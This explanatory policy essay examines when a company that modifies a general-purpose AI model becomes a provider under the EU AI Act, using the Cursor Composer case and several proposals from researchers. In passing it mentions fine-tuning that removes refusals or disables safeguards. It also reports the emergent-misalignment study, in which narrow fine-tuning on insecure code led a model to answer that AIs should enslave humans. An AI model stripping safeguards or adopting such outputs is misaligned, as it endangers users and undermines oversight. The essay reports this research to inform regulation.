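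This can happen only if the original took between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, because below that range any modification large enough to bring the total past 10^25 uses more than a third of the original compute. The Commission could still find that the modification significantly changed the systemic risk, or designate the model. But the April draft covered the case automatically, and the Commission did not explain in the final text why it removed the rule.

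### A real case: Cursor's Composer models

In July 2025 the Commission thought few modifications would meet its criterion, which it called "primarily forward-looking". Eight months later, a well-known product seems to have exceeded the threshold by a wide margin.

Cursor, a San Francisco company that makes a programming tool, released a coding model called Composer 2 in March 2026. Users noticed references to Kimi, a family of open models from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and Cursor confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the compute used for the final model went into training the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training.

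On those figures, Cursor used three times the original compute, which is nine times the threshold. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) reports the same statement as referring to a quarter of the "pretraining", which would put Cursor at least as far above the threshold. The successor, Composer 2.5, has the same base. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) gives Cursor's share of Composer 2.5's total compute as 85%, which would put Cursor's compute at about 17 times the threshold.

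These are the company's own rounded figures, and it has not published how it calculated them. But a modifier passes the one-third test once its share of the combined compute exceeds a quarter, so Cursor's figure for Composer 2 would have to be three times too high to change the result. The use of reinforcement learning probably does not change the result either. Even if all of Cursor's training were reinforcement learning, with ten attempts generated for each one used, and only the parameter updates counted, Composer 2 would still be at about twice the threshold.

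Control over the weights is slightly less clear. Moonshot said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that Cursor did its reinforcement learning on a platform run by a third company, Fireworks AI. Fireworks supplied the infrastructure, but Cursor directed the training and sells the resulting model under its own name, so Cursor looks like the modifier.

Cursor's best counterargument is probably that a coding model is not general-purpose. The April draft listed a model trained only on code as one that might fall outside the definition, but the Commission dropped that example from the final text and stated that "text" includes code. Composer also started from a general model, so the argument would work only if Composer had lost much of that model's breadth.

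If Composer is general-purpose and Cursor supplies it in the EU, the systemic-risk threshold also matters. Kimi K2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Composer 2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. When the formula uses active parameters, as the April draft recommended, Composer 2.5's total training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP if Moonshot trained the base on more than about 8 trillion tokens. For Composer 2, the figure is about 13 trillion. Several far smaller models in the Commission's annex were trained on more data than that, so Cursor may well have to notify the Commission as well as provide documentation.

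## Rival positions: measured behaviour, added risk, or duties on the original provider

By Cursor's own figures, Composer 2 easily exceeds the one-third compute threshold, but those figures do not show how differently it behaves from the Kimi model it is built on. A developer who uses little compute to train away a model's refusals may make it far more dangerous and still stay well below the threshold. Some researchers would therefore measure the change in behaviour or look for new risks. Others would put most of the responsibility on the original provider.

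### Measuring the change in behaviour

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) accepts that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one. It proposes measuring how far the model's behaviour has moved from the original's, as one possible factor in the legal decision. The study is one of those produced by a pool of 15 outside experts, which the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, assembled to study the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The experts also gave input on the guidelines during the consultation, but the study gives its authors' opinion, not the Commission's.

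Their preferred measure compares capability profiles. Testers give the original and modified models tasks of graded difficulty and estimate the level each can handle in four broad cognitive domains. The distance between the models is the sum of the absolute differences between their scores. If the original scores 3, 4, 3 and 4 and the modified model scores 3, 4, 4 and 6, the distance is 3. The authors chose a sum because the distances from successive modifications can be added together, as long as the modifications do not push the same capability in opposite directions. That would help when one company fine-tunes a model that another has already fine-tuned.

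The alternative is to compare individual answers with a measure called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement):

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree by chance. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every answer option, and a simpler one uses only the chosen answers. Suppose both models get 80% of a set of four-option questions right. If they were independent, they would both be right on 64% of the questions and pick the same wrong answer on another 1.3%, so expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 90%, CAPA is about 0.71. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than independent models would have.

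In this example the capability profile may be unchanged, because both models are equally accurate. The profile can also change a lot while CAPA changes only a little, for instance if a modified model answers every question as before up to some level of difficulty and then does much better on the next level.

Pacchiardi and colleagues favour profiles because the Act defines general-purpose models by their range of tasks, and because CAPA depends heavily on the choice of questions. But a profile shows what a model can do, not what it tends to do. They acknowledge this and leave measures of propensities to future work. This gap is serious because a model that has lost its refusals may have exactly the same abilities as before.

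They also consider proxies that are easier to measure, such as the money, compute or data used in the modification. The one-third test is one such proxy. But modification methods differ in efficiency. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, uses less compute than full fine-tuning. Quantisation, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision, can change behaviour without any training. Removing a skill is also much easier than adding one.

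The paper therefore outlines an experiment for each common method. Researchers would systematically vary the proxy across several models, measure the change in capability profile, and adopt a threshold only if the proxy predicts that change well. The paper does not carry out these experiments.

They also do not set a threshold for the behavioural measures, so for now a company could measure a distance of 3 and still not know whether it was a provider. They regard the threshold as a policy choice, and they had no data on how many modified models would exceed each possible one. Their approach is attractive because it measures something close to the guidelines' condition, a significant change in generality or capabilities.

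### Compute plus a search for new risks

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose keeping the compute threshold and adding a second trigger. They attribute the threshold, one third of the original model's compute, to the April 2025 draft, but it first appeared in the final guidelines.

The second trigger is "consequence scanning", a structured look at how a modification could affect everyone concerned. It draws on Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, an engineering method that ranks possible failures by severity, frequency and ease of detection. If the scan reveals major new risks, the modifier becomes a provider however little compute it used. It would take on the ordinary model duties if any risk relevant to the Act changed, and the extra safety duties as well if systemic risk changed.

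| Modification | Hacker and Holweg's view | One-third test alone |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt (standing instructions to the model) | Insubstantial, unless it adds a major risk, such as an order to produce hate speech | Not a provider |
| Retrieval from ordinary company documents | Insubstantial | Not a provider |
| Retrieval from sensitive sources, such as nuclear safety data | Possibly substantial | Not a provider |
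| Light fine-tuning on harmless data | Usually insubstantial | Not a provider |
| Fine-tuning on biased or risky data | Substantial | Provider only above the threshold |
| Reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback | Generally substantial | Provider only above the threshold |
| Changing parameters to disable safeguards | Substantial | Provider only above the threshold |

The best argument for the hybrid test is a case the paper describes, in which a company takes a model with systemic risk and fine-tunes it on hate speech. The original provider did not do the fine-tuning, and the resulting chatbot is not a high-risk system, so nobody has to assess the new model's risks unless the company counts as a model provider.

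The legal basis is less convincing, because Hacker and Holweg apply Article 25, which concerns high-risk systems, to models by analogy. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that the Act's definition of substantial modification does not directly apply to general-purpose models, because they have no "intended purpose".

The duties also fit the risks poorly. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a model that falsely accuses a professor of a crime after being fine-tuned on news reports. Under their test, the company that fine-tuned it becomes a provider. But unless the model has systemic risk, the company mainly has to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data. None of these duties requires it to check whether the model defames people.

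The authors propose a new intermediate set of duties. Companies that make substantial modifications would carry out a proportionate risk evaluation before release, while those that make minor ones would need only an internal analysis and documentation. They suggest that an amendment to the AI Act could give the Commission a mandate to clarify the rules in a delegated act. The 2026 amendment left the question of modified models open.

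Their test would also affect who is liable for harm. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as a manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg argue that the AI Act's concept of substantial modification should apply here, so that a new model provider would automatically count as a manufacturer. The provider would be liable for death, injury, damage to consumers' property and loss of their data, but not for defects outside the part it modified. National tort law would still cover other harms, such as discrimination and defamation, whether or not the company is a provider.

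One proposal for working out who caused a harm is to run the same tests on the original and the modified model. If only the modified model produces the harmful output, the modifier would be responsible. This works only if someone still has the original, so the proposal includes a voluntary repository of unmodified models.

### Duties on the original provider

In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, ask which companies should have duties at all. They wrote before the Commission published its guidelines. Their term "downstream developer" roughly matches the guidelines' "downstream modifier", but also covers companies that only add software around a model.

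One argument for starting with original providers is that they are fewer and generally have more money and staff than modifiers, who are numerous and varied. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year.

An original provider could be required to test how easily others can make its model dangerous, and to leave a safety margin for likely modifications. If it offers fine-tuning through an API, it could also vet customers, monitor their training data and block jobs above a certain size, such as 10% of the original training compute. Some providers already take some of these measures.

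Placing the duties on the original provider has considerable drawbacks. Providers might forbid useful modifications to protect themselves, or store customers' data for longer to monitor them. A regulator could not act directly against a reckless modifier. Many of the measures are also impractical for open models, because the provider can't see what people do with the weights after downloading them.

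Regulating modifiers directly would let the authority intervene, but it would burden many small firms, some of which know too little about the original model to assess the risks. The remaining option, voluntary guidance and clearer tort law, avoids new regulation but may give companies too little reason to act.

Williams and colleagues combine these options. They recommend voluntary guidance for both original providers and modifiers, and binding duties on original providers. They would add binding duties on modifiers only once there is evidence that they are necessary. These duties would apply only if the original model was already regulated and the modifier either had knowingly weakened its safeguards or had other reason to expect unacceptable risks. Such a modifier would have to register and show either that its changes did not raise the risk to an unacceptable level or that it had dealt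 with the risk.

Under one proposal, heavy use of compute would be one warning sign. The threshold "might initially be set very high", such as 10% of the compute figure that brings original models into the regime. If that figure were 10^25 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the Commission's fallback threshold for models with systemic risk.

### Where the model ends

A more basic objection applies to all of these tests. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can tell whether a company has modified a model without first defining what a model is. The Act defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model", and they find that the guidelines do not clearly define it either.

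They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and the architecture needed to run them. A system adds an interface and anything else that connects the model to its surroundings. On this definition, a LoRA adapter is part of the model, but a system prompt or document database is not. This would remove the first three rows of the table above from the debate. For example, a company that adds nuclear safety documents to a chatbot would have changed only the system, however risky the result.

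The definition is unclear about safety filters. Sun and colleagues say at one point that a filter with trained parameters may be part of the model, but later treat output filters as parts of the system. The difference matters if a company removes a filter and changes nothing else.

Sun and colleagues' criticism of the Joint Research Centre study also seems too strong. Pacchiardi and colleagues offer no formal definition, but they list prompting, added tools and different sampling methods as techniques that leave the underlying model unmodified. The criticism fits Hacker and Holweg better, because under their test a company can become a model provider by writing a prompt. Sun and colleagues do not claim to settle how much fine-tuning makes a new model, which is the question the one-third test addresses.

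### Does compute predict change?

Paragraph 65 of the guidelines cites no experiment to support the European Commission's expectation that modifications above the threshold change a model significantly. The stronger evidence against the test concerns modifications far below the threshold.

Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Davidson and others on ways to improve a model after it has been trained. Most of the techniques improved benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Some were prompts or added tools, which do not alter the model, so the study does not show that all these gains came from modifications. Williams and colleagues also describe research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets accidentally weakened models' safety training.

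The best-known example is what researchers call emergent misalignment, in which narrow training has broad harmful effects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying insecure code without warning the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to coding, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as that AIs should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the apparent purpose of the code mattered too. Turner and colleagues later produced similar effects in much smaller models, including one with half a billion parameters.

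OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training compute, so any comparison is rough. If each example had 1,000 tokens, the fine-tuning used 6 million tokens, or 1/2,500,000 of the compute needed to train the same model on 15 trillion tokens.

This is good evidence that a small modification can change behaviour widely. It is weaker evidence that the modifier should be treated as a provider, because strange answers in a fifth of responses to selected questions do not necessarily mean that systemic risk has changed. The experiment also poses a problem for the Joint Research Centre study's preferred measure, because a capability profile is not designed to detect this kind of change.

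The Commission's main defence is that the test is only indicative, so the Commission can still treat a low-compute modifier as a provider. In April 2025 the AI Office also admitted that training compute is an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but considered it the best measure for legal certainty and judged benchmarks too immature. It was discussing which models count as general-purpose, but the same reasoning supports a compute test for modifiers. However, the threshold provides less certainty if the Commission readily departs from it.

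The experiments that Pacchiardi and colleagues outlined could settle much of this disagreement if they also measured propensities. Researchers would need to fine-tune the same models with varying amounts of compute and types of data. If the type of data explained most of the change in the models and the amount of compute explained very little, the one-third test would be hard to defend except as a way to keep the number of providers small.

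### What a small firm can afford

Estimating compute takes only simple arithmetic. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that companies should find it fairly easy to check the separate 10^23 FLOP criterion for general-purpose models. The one-third test uses the same arithmetic when the original model's training compute is available. Behavioural tests take more work, and every modifier would have to run them, including the great majority that turn out not to be providers.

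Pacchiardi and colleagues expect such testing to be "moderately burdensome" unless researchers find good proxies. Running the tests should take little compute. Putting 10,000 short multiple-choice questions through both models might take 10 million tokens, which uses about 0.3% of the compute of fine-tuning on a billion tokens. Paying staff to choose suitable tests and interpret the results will probably cost more. The full version of CAPA also needs answer probabilities that a model provider may not reveal.

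Hacker and Holweg concede that their full programme could be prohibitive for small firms. They offer a lighter version of consequence scanning, codes of conduct and documentation templates, with no reduction in liability. But even the lighter version requires judgement, and a firm has an interest in finding no major risks.

A trial would be more informative than further argument. The AI Office could ask several small firms to scan the same set of fine-tuned models, record the hours and costs, and compare their conclusions with those of expert testers. If firms often disagreed about the same model, the scan would be too unreliable to use for deciding who has legal duties, even if it were cheap.

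### What the original provider can foresee

The European Commission argues that original providers cannot foresee how modifications above the threshold change systemic risk. This does not settle whether they can foresee how smaller modifications change it, and the threshold works well only if they largely can. A modifier below the threshold normally has no duties for the model, so any assessment of the modified model's systemic risk depends on what the original provider anticipated.

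Williams and colleagues doubt that original providers can predict every dangerous modification. One possible remedy is a technical guarantee that a given amount of fine-tuning cannot change a model's behaviour beyond a certain limit, but Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no method that provides one and do not expect one soon.

A provider can still prepare for the obvious cases without such a guarantee. Before release, it can fine-tune its own model to remove the refusals, test what the model can then do, and decide whether to publish the weights. This would probably work better against deliberate attacks than against accidents like the one in the insecure-code experiment, where nothing in the training data mentioned enslaving humans.

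An authority could test how much providers can foresee by having them list, before release, the modifications they expect to be dangerous, and later comparing the lists with independent test results and real incidents. Incident data are limited so far. Williams and colleagues found verified cases of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", possibly because it is hard to prove that the modification caused the harm.

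That scarcity gives some support to the Commission's decision to start with a test that covers few modifiers. The Commission has said that its approach may change as technology and the market evolve, and it can revise the guidelines without amending the Act. But modifiers below the threshold have no duty to notify the Commission or document their changes, so the Commission may learn too little about those changes to judge whether the threshold is too high. The registration duty that Williams and colleagues describe could supply some of that information and would burden modifiers much less than full provider status.
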